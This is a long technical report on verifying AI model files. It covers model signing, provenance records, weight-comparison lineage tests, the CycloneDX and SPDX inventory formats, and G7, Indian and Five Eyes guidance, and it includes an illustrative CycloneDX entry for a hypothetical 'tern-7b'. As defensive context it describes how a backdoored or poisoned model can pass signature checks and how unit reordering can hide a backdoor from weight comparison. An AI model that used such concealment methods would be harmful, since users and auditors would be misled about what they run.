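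Suppose an insider alters a checkpoint during training. Training continues and produces a poisoned file, which the makers unknowingly hash and sign. On the user's machine, every hash matches, the signer's identity is correct, and the tool reports that verification succeeded. Google (2025) acknowledges that signing's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Ordinary software has the same weakness. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers got their code into the company's build process, and SolarWinds itself then signed the infected program. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of leaked signing keys, but it is more like the case of the poisoned checkpoint.

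The signature on the poisoned `tern-7b` becomes useful once someone finds the backdoor. The makers can identify the affected release by its hashes, and users can tell whether they have an exact copy. The signature also shows that the makers released the file themselves, so investigators know to look at the training process instead of the mirror.

An insider could also swap the weights after training but before the makers sign them. CoSAI therefore advises makers to sign a model as early as possible and to sign again when they publish it. Anyone who compared the two manifests would notice a swap made between the two signings.

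### What a signed build record adds

CoSAI distinguishes an OMS signature, which users can check to verify a file's contents, from a signed provenance claim. In a provenance claim, an identified party states that a model came from a particular process with particular inputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for such claims that was developed for ordinary software. In 2023, Google proposed using it for models as the next step after signatures, because users can't learn everything they want to know about a model from its signature.

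For a model, the record would need to identify the training code, its settings, the datasets, any model used as a starting point, and the finished weights. CoSAI also wants makers to record where each dataset came from, its version and hash, how they processed it, and how much of each source they used. If a supplier had fine-tuned `tern-7b`, the record would include the original model's hash. The firm with 300 applications could then search for that hash and find the five fine-tuned models that its earlier search missed.

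A build record can also help against the altered checkpoint. If the training software signs each checkpoint and checks the signature before resuming, it will reject the insider's version.

CoSAI recommends that a trusted build system generate the provenance record. It argues that, to hide their involvement, attackers would have to compromise both the system that produces the model and the one that issues signing certificates. This seems optimistic where signing is automatic, because a compromised training system could request a valid certificate in the normal way. Outsiders are also unlikely to catch a false record, since they can seldom reproduce the training.

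Makers can also sign other claims about a model, such as a benchmark score. CoSAI considers signed claims useful because inspecting a model reveals so little about its behaviour. But a true claim may not be very informative. The makers of PoisonGPT could have signed an accurate ToxiGen score, and it would have been almost the same as the original model's.

If researchers found a flaw in a training library, the linked records that Safronov and colleagues propose would also let a company trace which models it had trained with that library. Safronov and colleagues compared their design with existing formats feature by feature but did not measure how well it works in practice.

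The table compares the two safeguards at each point where someone could alter a model. It assumes that users verify the signature and know who should have signed.

| Where the change happens | Does the maker's signature reveal it? | What a signed build record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, before the makers hash it | No | Identifies the models that used the data, once someone finds the problem |
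| Checkpoint during training | No | Reveals the change if the software signs and verifies every checkpoint |
| Storage, between training and publication | Only if the makers signed right after training | A hash of the original training output for comparison |
| Publisher's account | Yes, unless the attacker can also sign as the publisher | Little |
| Reused or lookalike name | Yes | Little |
| Conversion to another format | No, because the new file needs a new signature | Identifies the original and whoever converted it |
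| Hub or mirror | Yes | Little |

CoSAI describes three stages of adoption. An organisation starts by signing its models, then links the signatures of derived models to those of the originals, and finally adds detailed records that software can check against the organisation's rules. Before using a model, it would check whether it trusts the signer, then whether the files are intact, and then whether any other signed claims meet its rules. Most organisations will have to handle gaps in the records, because a supplier with full records may have started from a model that has none.

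CoSAI recommends OMS for all this, but its endorsement is not independent, because Mihai Maruseac of Google, an editor of its guidance, also leads the OpenSSF project that developed the format. The project's developers started with signatures and left provenance for later. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a developer called ralphbean notes that signatures, SLSA records and bills of materials can all use the same type of signed statement. A supplier could therefore ship them together.

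### Who signs models now

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and is the first major hub to do so. It signs each model just before publication, so the signature alone would not reveal a change made between training and signing.

NVIDIA illustrates its "signed" badge with a catalogue page for Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify signatures in the catalogue with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that they have the copy NVIDIA published, but doesn't prove that it matches Meta's original. NVIDIA also instructs users to download the certificate from the catalogue's servers. Anyone who downloads it together with the model is relying on those servers not having been compromised, so it would be safer to use a copy of the certificate obtained earlier.

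IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models but describes the feature as experimental. Its instructions specify the IBM identity that users should expect, so that they can reject a valid signature made by somebody else. IBM also warns that verification fails if any files in the folder have been added, removed or modified.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. Uploaders don't have to do anything extra, which should encourage adoption. But the hub would also sign a model that someone had altered before uploading it, or one uploaded from a stolen account. If a hub let people reuse deleted account names, and its certificates identified accounts only by name, the new owner of a name could sign as the old one.

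OpenSSF's statement that users of such a hub know nobody has tampered with what they download is true only of changes made after the upload. CoSAI similarly claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but it does so only if users verify the signature.

Many people will not run a separate command every time they download a model, so verification probably has to be automatic. Google said in 2023 that it was working to build signing and verification into the functions that save and load models. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a tool that validates signed models in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In April 2025, Red Hat still described integration with hubs such as Hugging Face as a future possibility.

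### Testing a claimed lineage

When a supplier provides no build record, or a customer doubts the record, someone who has the weights of two models can test whether they are related. Suppose a supplier says it trained a model from scratch, but a customer suspects it is a fine-tuned `tern-7b`. Fine-tuning often changes most weights only slightly, so a tester can compare the two models' weights position by position. Two models trained separately from different random starting weights should not match this closely.

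The tester also needs to know how easily a match could arise by chance. One method uses the fact that reordering a network's internal units doesn't change its answers. If the supplier started from its own random weights, the order of its units is accidental and should match `tern-7b` no better than a shuffled order.

The tester therefore calculates how well the models match with one model's units in their actual order, then repeats the calculation for 999 random orders. If the models are unrelated, the actual order has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating all the others, provided the starting weights were random and the training treated all units alike. This chance is the test's false-alarm rate. A customer who compared one model with 500 possible ancestors would get, on average, up to one false alarm in every two searches. More shuffles and a stricter threshold would reduce this.

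The test carries no comparable guarantee of finding every related model. The rate of misses depends on how the supplier changed the model, so researchers have to measure it on models whose history they know. A 4-bit conversion should be easy to recognise, because each weight stays close to its original value. Extensive retraining makes the match weaker. A distilled model may have no weights that can be compared position by position with the original's.

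A supplier could also hide the connection by reordering the units before release, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin did to hide a backdoor from their own weight comparisons. The tester can first pair the most similar units in the two models. But this pairing makes even unrelated models look somewhat alike, so the tester has to judge the match on other weights that were not used for the pairing.

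A strong match shows that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third. It also cannot show that a model is safe. The backdoored copy of `tern-7b` differs in so few weights that it would match the original almost perfectly.

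## What can existing inventory standards record about a model file?

A supplier can record most of what a customer would need to know about `tern-7b` in either of the two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. Both have fields for hashes, lineage and the libraries a model needs. Neither has a field for whether the model needs `trust_remote_code`, or a field designed for the format of its weights. A supplier can add these facts in custom fields, but other companies' tools won't check for them.

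### How CycloneDX describes a model

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, develops CycloneDX, and the standards body Ecma International publishes it as a standard. The current edition, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), covers version 1.7. CycloneDX has supported models since version 1.5, and OWASP calls an inventory of a model a machine learning bill of materials (ML-BOM).

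OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, advises suppliers to list a whole model repository as one component, with each file as a component inside it. Its main example is Qwen-7B, a language model from Alibaba with eight safetensors weight files and several Python scripts. The model has a package URL that ends in a commit identifier, and each file has a similar URL with its file name added. The Qwen3-8B-GGUF repository holds several conversions of one model at different levels of precision. Each conversion has its own URL, so a customer could see which one a product contains.

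Suppliers list a model's ancestors in a field named `pedigree`. OWASP wants them to record fine-tuning, format conversion, adapters and quantization there. Each ancestor is a full component, so it can have its own hash. It can also link to its own inventory, as in CycloneDX's example of a text-to-speech model. But in OWASP's example of a model derived from Meta's Llama 3.2, the ancestor's package URL has no commit identifier, so a reader can't tell which revision of Meta's files the developers started from.

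Another field, `formulation`, describes how the developers trained the model, including the PyTorch version, the processors and the steps they followed. Suppliers can put this information in a separate document and restrict who sees it, which may suit those that regard their training methods as trade secrets.

OWASP's examples are not yet consistent. They classify Qwen-7B's safetensors files as data but a GGUF file as a model, and they list one Python script as a file and another as a library. A customer searching for scripts would have to check both types. One example marks a tokenizer with its class name, but CycloneDX's list of reserved names calls for a true-or-false value. Suppliers also can't paste the examples into an inventory unchanged, because the examples contain comments, which JSON does not allow.

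### How SPDX describes a model

Version 3.0.1 of SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, groups its fields into profiles. Only the Core profile is mandatory, according to SPDX, so a supplier can produce a valid SPDX inventory of an AI product without using the AI or Dataset profiles.

The AI profile in SPDX 3.0 describes a model as an `AIPackage`, which has all the fields of an ordinary software package. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists the additional fields, such as the model's type, training settings, limitations and energy use. The Dataset profile covers where data came from, how it was collected and processed, and whether it contains sensitive personal information.

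SPDX records each connection between components as a separate statement. SPDX's *RelationshipType* defines the available relationships, including `descendantOf` for lineage, `trainedOn` for training data and `dependsOn` for libraries. Another relationship, `hasDataFile`, links a product to its data files, such as AI model files, but by definition does not imply dependency. A supplier that used only `hasDataFile` would leave the model out of the product's dependency tree, where a customer is most likely to look.

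A supplier can also describe fine-tuning in SPDX's free-text field `informationAboutTraining`. If it wrote "fine-tuned from tern-7b" there and left out `descendantOf`, the firm with 300 applications would have to search that text to find the connection to tern-7b.

SPDX's *AI* lists two conformance rules specific to the AI profile, both about licences. Each model must have a declared licence and a concluded licence, which is the one the inventory's author believes applies. An entry can satisfy both rules without giving a hash or an ancestor. SPDX (2024) recommends hashes but does not require them, even in the Lite profile, a short list of essentials for companies new to SBOMs.

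The SPDX AI Working Group publishes a minimal example describing a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The example gives the energy used for each prediction, the number of passes through the training data and an accuracy score. It has no list of files, neither of the licence statements that the profile requires, and no hash that customers could use to check that they had received the right file.

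### Which facts have a field

| What a customer needs to know | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Earlier model | `pedigree` | `descendantOf` |
| Library versions needed to run the model | A component for each library, plus `dependencies` | A package for each library, plus `dependsOn` |
| Library versions used in training | `formulation` | A package for each library, plus `usesTool` |
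| Custom scripts | A component for each script | A file record for each script, plus `contains` |
| File format of the weights | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Whether the model needs `trust_remote_code` | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

The closest field to file format in both standards is the media type, a label such as `image/png`. The general label for binary data, `application/octet-stream`, would apply to both pickle and safetensors files. File names are more helpful. `model.safetensors` is fairly clear, but `pytorch_model.bin` does not show that the file uses pickle, and a supplier can rename any file.

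Both formats can list custom scripts, but a listing does not show whether the product runs the listed copy or downloads a newer one.

A supplier can record such facts in CycloneDX as properties, the name-value pairs that Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* provides for data it does not officially support. SPDX has an optional Extension profile for a similar purpose. Either would work between two companies that had agreed on the names. But a firm with hundreds of suppliers would probably receive the same fact under many different names, or not at all.

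### An entry for `tern-7b`

Suppose the makers of `tern-7b` fine-tuned it from their own earlier model, `tern-7b-base`. A short CycloneDX inventory for the safetensors version could look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "tern-7b",
      "publisher": "Tern",
      "name": "tern/tern-7b",
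      "version": "7c2e91ab04d6f83e5b19c720ae64d3f81905b7ec",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/tern/tern-7b@7c2e91ab04d6f83e5b19c720ae64d3f81905b7ec",
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "tern/tern-7b-base",
            "purl": "pkg:huggingface/tern/tern-7b-base@d80b4f1726ea93c571fd0b8e9342ac6de517f0b4"
          }
        ]
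      },
      "components": [
        {
          "type": "data",
          "name": "model.safetensors",
          "hashes": [
            {
              "alg": "SHA-256",
              "content": "91c4a7d25b08e36fc19d742a0f6be5837ad41c90e25f86b348c0d91e6a37f5b2"
            }
          ],
          "properties": [
            { "name": "tern:format", "value": "safetensors" }
          ]
        },
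        {
          "type": "file",
          "name": "modeling_tern.py",
          "hashes": [
            {
              "alg": "SHA-256",
              "content": "e83f1b649c2d70a5d4e8173b62fa0c9eb517d3480ae6c27f39b48d51f06c2e9a"
            }
          ]
        }
      ],
      "properties": [
        { "name": "tern:trust_remote_code", "value": "true" }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "library",
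      "bom-ref": "transformers",
      "name": "transformers",
      "version": "5.3.0",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/transformers@5.3.0"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "tern-7b", "dependsOn": ["transformers"] }
  ]
}
```

The lines mean the following, from top to bottom:

| Line | What it records |
|---|---|
| `bomFormat`, `specVersion` | This is a CycloneDX inventory that follows version 1.7 of the standard |
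| `version` (the first) | This is the first edition of the inventory |
| `components` (the first) | The list of models and libraries begins here |
| `type` | The component is a model |
| `bom-ref` | A label for the model, for use elsewhere in the inventory |
| `publisher`, `name` | Who published the model, and its name on Hugging Face |
| `version` (the second) | The commit, which fixes the exact state of the repository |
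| `purl` | The package URL, which combines the hub, account, model name and commit |
| `pedigree`, `ancestors` | The makers derived the model from this commit of `tern-7b-base` |
| `components` (the second) | The list of files inside the model begins here |
| `model.safetensors`, `hashes` | The weights file, the hashing method (`alg`) and the hash itself (`content`) |
| `tern:format` | The file format, in a property that the makers invented |
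| `modeling_tern.py`, `hashes` | The custom script and its hash |
| `tern:trust_remote_code` | The model loads only with this setting on, again in an invented property |
| `transformers` and the lines around it | The library that loads the model, with its version and package URL |
| `dependencies` | The model needs Transformers in order to run |

With this entry, a customer can search for the hash of a bad weights file, for a flawed version of Transformers, or for any model derived from `tern-7b-base`. To search for the last two facts about loading, a customer must know the names the makers invented for them. OWASP advises companies to register the prefix of such names, here `tern:`, so that two companies don't use the same one.

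The entry is valid but omits the configuration, the tokenizer, the chat template, PyTorch, Python and the model card that OWASP recommends for every model. If the supplier shipped the whole folder, the customer would also receive `pytorch_model.bin`, which the inventory would not list.

CycloneDX has a separate field where suppliers can declare a list complete, incomplete or unknown. But Ecma International notes that the standard defines no mechanism for enforcing accuracy or completeness. A validator would accept this inventory even if `tern:trust_remote_code` were wrongly set to `false` or the hash belonged to a different file.

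### Germany's file properties

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes TR-03183-2, a technical guideline on SBOMs. It is meant to show manufacturers early what EU law will require, and BSI (2024) described it as recommended, not obligatory. In September 2024, BSI added four required fields, which record a component's actual file name and whether the component is executable, an archive or structured. According to FOSSA, a company that sells SBOM tools, the last three each allow only two answers, such as "executable" or "non-executable".

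The executable property would be the most useful for models if suppliers agreed on how to apply it. An operating system can't start `pytorch_model.bin` as a program, so many suppliers would probably call it non-executable. But loading it can run commands, so another supplier could reasonably call it executable. Customers would learn little from conflicting labels for the same file.

The archive property does distinguish the two weights files in the `tern-7b` folder, because only the PyTorch file is a ZIP archive. This is a coincidence, since a `.keras` file is also a ZIP archive, while a plain pickle file made without PyTorch is not, and can be just as dangerous. Both weights files are structured in the ordinary sense of the word, so the third property would not distinguish them. A customer would learn more from the file name, which the guideline also requires, than from these three properties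 together.

### How the SPDX fields came about

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers developed SPDX's AI and Dataset profiles. A working group formed in 2021 and had held 82 online meetings by May 2024, with 92 participants, 20 of whom attended more than six. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. It required only a small number of them because it cared more about adoption than completeness. SPDX published the profiles in version 3.0 on 16 April 2024.

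The group changed some fields in response to public comments. After someone at a 2023 conference asked whether users could search the energy figures, it replaced the free text for those figures with structured values, but it kept the description of training as free text.

Rajbahadur and colleagues extracted 46 requirements from eight studies of how organisations might use such an inventory, and found that SPDX could represent all of them. It could also represent 13 of 14 items that two articles of the EU AI Act require. These results show that the format can hold the information, sometimes only in a general comment field, but not that suppliers will provide it. Several of the researchers also helped to write the specification, and the outside groups that reviewed the 46 requirements said they would need more time for a line-by-line check.

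The team also interviewed ten practitioners who had not worked on the specification and asked what they would want to know about an AI system. SPDX 3.0 had a field for everything they suggested except configuration and deployment, which the working group had postponed because this information is hard to capture. `trust_remote_code` would belong in those two categories.

The group has proposed adding both in SPDX 3.1. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the new version updates the AI profile and increases relationship types from 59 to 76. A first release candidate, meant for testing, came out in January 2026. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) had not listed a final version by 12 October.

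### TAIBOM's signed links

TAIBOM is a scheme of signed records from Safronov and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the British company NquiringMinds. It requires the hashes and signatures that an ordinary CycloneDX or SPDX inventory can omit. It also has a record for the whole running system, where a supplier could state which script and which library versions load `tern-7b`, but it has no specific field for `trust_remote_code` either.

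Safronov and colleagues exaggerate the weaknesses of the existing formats. SPDX can record whether a dataset was used for training or testing, through the relationships `trainedOn` and `testedOn`, although they write that it cannot. CycloneDX lets suppliers describe workflows explicitly under `formulation`, although they write that it lacks such descriptions. TAIBOM differs from these formats mainly in making the links and signatures compulsory. That would make the records more useful, but it would also exclude any model whose makers had not kept such records from the start.

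### What the AIRS pilots found

In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe three pilot projects at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They first tried to write a better inventory, but eventually replaced most of it with tests.

In the first pilot, the team designed an AI bill of materials with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. Filling it in by hand was too much work to repeat for many models. Many answers also relied on statements by the model's publisher that nobody could check, and completing the form did not mean that the team understood the model's security.

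The second pilot applied the form to the laboratory's internal AI platform and to Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that Meta had not published. Nathanson and colleagues concluded that an inventory can list a system's parts but not show how they combine to create a weakness. They recommended asking only for facts that somebody can verify, allowing "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer, and giving developers and operators separate forms. An operator knows which loader it uses, for example, but not what data the developer trained on.

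For the third pilot, the team built AIRS (AI Risk Scanning), a framework that runs tests and records the results. It has 41 fields, eight of them mandatory. Three of the mandatory fields concern loading: which file formats the loader accepts, what a scan of the files found, and what the loader blocked. The team tried AIRS on a 4-bit conversion of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The loader blocked a pickle file and also a safetensors file in which the team had changed one byte.

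The framework's tests of model behaviour were much weaker. One test checked for signs that certain material had been in the model's training data. On 30 items, it scored 0.65 for contaminated material and 0.51 for a control, while guessing would score 0.5. Nathanson and colleagues treat such results as a reason to look more closely, not as proof.

The pilots are useful accounts of one laboratory's experience. They did not measure how many problems tests caught that an inventory had missed, so they cannot show how much safer testing makes a system. However, other organisations seem likely to have the same difficulties with unverifiable answers and manual work.

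In October 2025, Nathanson and colleagues compared AIRS with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 and found that neither standard had a dedicated place for loader rules or test results. They also found almost no overlap between AIRS and CycloneDX beyond basic identification. That finding understates what CycloneDX can record, since OWASP's later guide shows how to use it for adapters and 4-bit conversions. CycloneDX 1.7 still has no dedicated place for loader rules, and a supplier could attach test results only as general evidence for a claim.

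CycloneDX 2.0 may make such evidence easier to exchange. CycloneDX announced the new version for autumn 2026, and Ecma International is expected to approve it in December. A 2.0 inventory will record who reached each conclusion, the tool and method they used, and how confident they are. A supplier's claim that a file is safe could then appear beside an independent tester's disagreement. The announcement does not mention fields for a model's file format or loading code.

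### How much of an entry software can fill in

Rajbahadur and colleagues report a trial at a large multinational software company between June and September 2024. A team of security specialists, data scientists and developers tried to automatically complete SPDX inventories for other organisations' models, using information from websites and services such as Hugging Face. They filled 40% of the fields. The team also tested whether they could produce a model card from an inventory, and found that the inventory could supply 60% of the fields in the company's existing cards.

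Both figures come from one company, and Rajbahadur and colleagues do not state how many models the team tried or which fields it could fill. The 40% might include the hash and the ancestor, which would help a customer looking for a compromised model, or it might be mostly names, dates and licences. A field also counts as filled whether or not the answer is true.

A generator can take the names, commits and files of `tern-7b` from its repository and calculate the hashes itself. Newer tools also read the model files. Pitloom, which SPDX announced in October 2026, extracts information from PyTorch, ONNX and safetensors files. But a generator cannot find the name of `tern-7b-base` if the makers did not write it in the safetensors header or on the model's page.

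Commercial pressure makes such omissions more likely. Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten people, including a machine-learning engineer at a start-up who said that the company usually gave documentation a low priority and that explaining its models later took a lot of time. An automatic generator can reduce the typing, but it can't recover a training history that nobody recorded.

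## What do government guidelines ask suppliers to disclose about models?

Government agencies have published two lists of what an AI bill of materials should contain, one from the G7 countries and one from India. Both cover the software a model depends on, and the G7 list also includes a hash. Neither has an element for the file format of a model's weights or for whether loading the model runs custom code. In separate guidance, agencies from eight countries warn organisations that use models about unsafe file formats, but they do not ask suppliers to declare a format. None of these documents is legally binding.

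### The G7 list

On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*. CISA refers readers of its own 2026 minimum elements to this guidance. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries wrote it with the European Commission, and the German and Italian agencies led the work. The French agency, ANSSI, writes in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that the agencies will probably adapt the list as AI develops.

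The agencies had outlined the idea a year earlier in a concept paper, which Germany's agency, the BSI, presents in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That paper named only broad categories of information, called clusters. Experts from the G7 countries worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026, adding some clusters and dropping others.

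The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that the elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation. The law firm Morgan Lewis also calls the guidance voluntary, but suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that it could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act.

The tables in the G7 document list 50 elements in seven clusters, two more than Friedman and Leiserson count. The metadata cluster (10 elements) describes the inventory itself, including its author and the author's digital signature. System-level properties (9) cover the AI system as a whole, for example how data moves through it. The model cluster has 13 elements and the dataset cluster has 10. The infrastructure cluster (2) covers the software and hardware needed to run the system. Security properties (4) include protective measures,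 certifications and links to information about known flaws, and the last cluster (2) covers performance figures such as uptime. The agencies still expect suppliers to produce an ordinary SBOM as well.

### The thirteen model elements

If the makers of `tern-7b` filled in the model cluster, their entries might look like this:

| Element | Entry for `tern-7b` |
|---|---|
| Model name | `tern-7b` |
| Model identifier | Its package URL, with the commit |
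| Model version | The release number, or "unknown" |
| Model timestamp | The date of the latest update |
| Model producer | Tern, and any other company that helped train it |
| Model description | Abilities, known limitations, the earlier model `tern-7b-base`, and the libraries it depends on |
| Model hash value | The hash of `model.safetensors` |
| Model hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| Model properties | The architecture and the number of weights |
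| Model input-output properties | Text in and text out, the type of tokenizer, and how much text it can handle at once |
| Model training properties | A link to a description of the training methods |
| Model licence | The terms of use, and whether the weights and training data are open |
| Model external references | Links to the model card and any research paper |

The hash would help most in a search for a bad model. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group uses the same phrase as CISA, "executable component artifact", which a supplier could read as excluding weights. But the group gives the hash of "the weights or model file" as an example, so a supplier who follows its list has little excuse to omit that hash. The example also includes "other model related artifacts", though, so a supplier could hash only the configuration file and still claim to have filled in the element.

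Lineage is part of the model description rather than a separate element. The agencies want suppliers to name any model they fine-tuned or distilled, along with known derivatives. Disclosing distillation is useful because comparing two models' weights may not reveal it. Listing derivatives would let a customer trace a flaw from the original model to the models adapted from it, though the makers of an open model rarely know everyone who has adapted it.

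A description written as free text is hard to search. The metadata cluster's dependency relationship is a better place for this information, as it covers one component "largely derived from" another. CISA dropped this wording from its own elements two months after the G7 list appeared, though it co-authored both documents. A supplier would therefore record `tern-7b-base` as a dependency of `tern-7b` under the G7 definition but not under CISA's.

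### Where the file format and loading code might go

The agencies ask for the format of datasets, giving JSON and XML as examples, but not the format of models. They do not explain this omission, although format usually matters more for security in models than in datasets.

A customer could sometimes work out the format from the hash. If the hash in the inventory matches that of the public `model.safetensors`, the product contains that file. This fails when the supplier has fine-tuned the model privately, because there is no public file to match. It also fails if the supplier hashes the arrays of numbers instead of the whole file, since the pickle and safetensors copies contain the same arrays.

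The loading libraries are better covered. An element called "infrastructure software" lists what a system needs to run, such as third-party libraries and runtime environments. For `tern-7b`, it would include Transformers, PyTorch and Python. But the supplier could also put Transformers in the model description, which mentions packages and libraries, or under "system components", which mentions other software tools. A customer's software would have to search all three. The ordinary SBOM avoids this problem for libraries.

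No element mentions scripts that come with a model. `modeling_tern.py` could count as a system component, and the commit in the model identifier would determine its contents if the product uses that commit. For `trust_remote_code` or a restricted loader, the nearest element is "security controls". The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group gives encryption, access controls and input filters as examples of these controls, and says the examples are not exhaustive. A careful supplier could add "loads weights with the restricted loader on", but nothing in the list would prompt it to do so.

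### India's guidelines

India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, published a list for AI models ten months before the G7 did. The list is in version 2.0 of CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM and HBOM*, dated 9 July 2025, which also covers inventories of hardware and encryption. Many of the list's 19 elements describe the model to a buyer: its type, performance, intended uses, uses to avoid and environmental impact.

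CERT-In's wording on software dependencies is the broadest in any of these lists. It asks suppliers to list "all software elements required to run the model", including frameworks, operating system requirements and proprietary software. Read literally, this includes `modeling_tern.py`, but suppliers would not have to disclose whether the product runs a fixed copy of that file.

CERT-In's AI list has no element for hashes, but it has one for "attestations", meaning a digital signature for the model or for the inventory. A supplier that signed the model with OpenSSF's format would also produce hashes of the model's files. Signing only the inventory would also satisfy the element, but it would give customers no way to identify the weights. CERT-In has since endorsed CISA's 2026 minimum elements, which include a hash, so a future version of the Indian list may add one.

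Like the G7 list, CERT-In asks for the format of datasets but not of models. It mentions lineage and scripts only in its best practices. For lineage, it advises keeping a record of a model's versions, retraining and modifications. A company could do this from the day it downloaded `tern-7b` without ever naming the original model. CERT-In also suggests including scripts, weights and configuration settings in the inventory so that others can reproduce results. That would make the inventory for `tern-7b` 14 GB, so CERT-In presumably means links to the files.

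CERT-In asks suppliers to list known vulnerabilities and their severity in the inventory, which NTIA advises against. CERT-In also asks suppliers to issue a VEX notice when someone discovers a flaw in a model. The same information could then exist in two places, and the copy in the inventory would go out of date first.

CERT-In writes that AI products supplied to government, public-sector and essential-service organisations "must be accompanied by AIBOM", and that for government and public-sector buyers the AIBOM must include the listed elements. But the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, in *CERT-In’s New BOM Guidelines* (2025), describes the framework as voluntary and not legally binding. A supplier would have to comply if a buyer wrote the list into a contract, which CERT-In encourages buyers to do.

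### A shorter list from a think tank

Friedman and Leiserson proposed their own list in June 2026 because they thought the G7's was too loose to serve as a minimum. Theirs has nine basic elements for a model: name, version, identifiers, integrity reference (a hash or equivalent), licence, supplier, origin, lineage and supporting documentation.

They distinguish the supplier, which provided the model to a company, from the origin, the organisation that first created, trained or published it. For the copy of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue, the supplier would be NVIDIA and the origin Meta. The G7 list includes only a producer. With both names, a customer who learned that somebody had tampered with a mirror could find the products whose models came from it.

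Lineage is a separate element of the inventory. If a supplier does not know something or refuses to disclose it, Friedman and Leiserson want the inventory to record openly that the information is missing. A customer could then distinguish a model with no known ancestor from one whose supplier left the lineage element blank.

The list has no element for file format. This is surprising because Friedman and Leiserson want elements that suppliers can easily obtain, that help with security and that everyone can fill in the same way. A supplier can find the format by inspecting the file, a customer who knows the format can refuse pickle files, and a short set of labels would cover most models. The list does include lineage, which is much harder to obtain and to describe consistently. Friedman and Leiserson call the list a starting point for discussion, so others could still add the format.

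For the loading code, the guidelines rely on a full SBOM of the AI system, which must accompany the model's entry. This SBOM would list Transformers and PyTorch but, like any ordinary SBOM, could miss a downloaded script and the `trust_remote_code` setting.

Friedman and Leiserson end their memo with sample legislative wording that would give an official 540 days to finalise minimum elements and require the official to consider 21 listed fields. The file format is not one of those fields either. They advise against fixing particular fields in a statute because the technology changes too quickly.

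### Advice to users about file formats

The clearest official advice on formats is in guidance that Australia's cyber security centre first published on 16 October 2025 (ASD's ACSC, 2025). Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US joined it in publishing an expanded version in March 2026. The list of changes in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) does not include the advice on formats, so that advice was probably in the original.

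*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, as published by New Zealand's NCSC, warns about malicious code in serialised models and in the scripts and other components that come with them. The agencies recommend formats that hold only weights or cannot execute code, "immutable graph formats", and safe loading settings such as PyTorch's `weights_only`.

The guidelines also say that these methods "rarely have significant downsides". This claim is reasonable for safetensors but too optimistic for loading settings, because PyTorch's restricted loader refused many harmless models in the PickleBall tests. Graph formats also vary in safety, as TensorFlow's SavedModel shows.

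The same guidance tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials and an SBOM, or equivalent documents, from their suppliers. The agencies suggest choosing models whose inventories list training data sources and known limitations. They do not suggest that inventories state the file format, although they explain why it matters. A buyer could ask each supplier which formats its product loads, but without a standard field for this, suppliers would have to answer each buyer by hand.

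NCSC-NZ and its partners point out that hashes and signatures compare a file with its source and cannot reveal changes made before publication. They also suggest that users could rely on reproducible builds, assembling a model from its components and verifying the result with a checksum. This suggestion is too broad, because the method can work for the software around a model but, as explained earlier, seldom works for the weights.

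The guidelines also warn that malware can be hidden in pieces among a model's weights or metadata, where antivirus software may not look. A format label would not reveal this, because a safetensors file can hold any numbers. But some program has to reassemble and run the pieces, so a customer who suspected such an attack would need to know exactly what code loads the model.

### The four documents compared

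| | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, May 2026 | CERT-In, July 2025 | Friedman and Leiserson, June 2026 | NCSC-NZ and partners, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | No element | No element | No element | Users should choose safer formats |
| Hash of the model | Yes | No element in the AI list | Yes, or an equivalent | Users should check it |
| Signature | On the inventory | On the model or the inventory | No element | Users should check it |
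| Lineage | Within the model description | Best practice only | Yes | No specific request for models |
| Software dependencies | Yes, in several elements | Yes | In the accompanying SBOM | Users should require an SBOM |
| Custom loading code | Not named | Not named, but within "all software elements" | Not named | A warning about hostile scripts |
| Status | Voluntary | Not legally binding | Proposal from a think tank | Advice to users |

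A signed G7 inventory that contains the hash of the weights lets a customer check the weights too, much like OpenSSF's signed manifest, so the signature protects more than the table suggests. The signer is the inventory's author, who may not be the model's original maker.

### Objections to the G7 list

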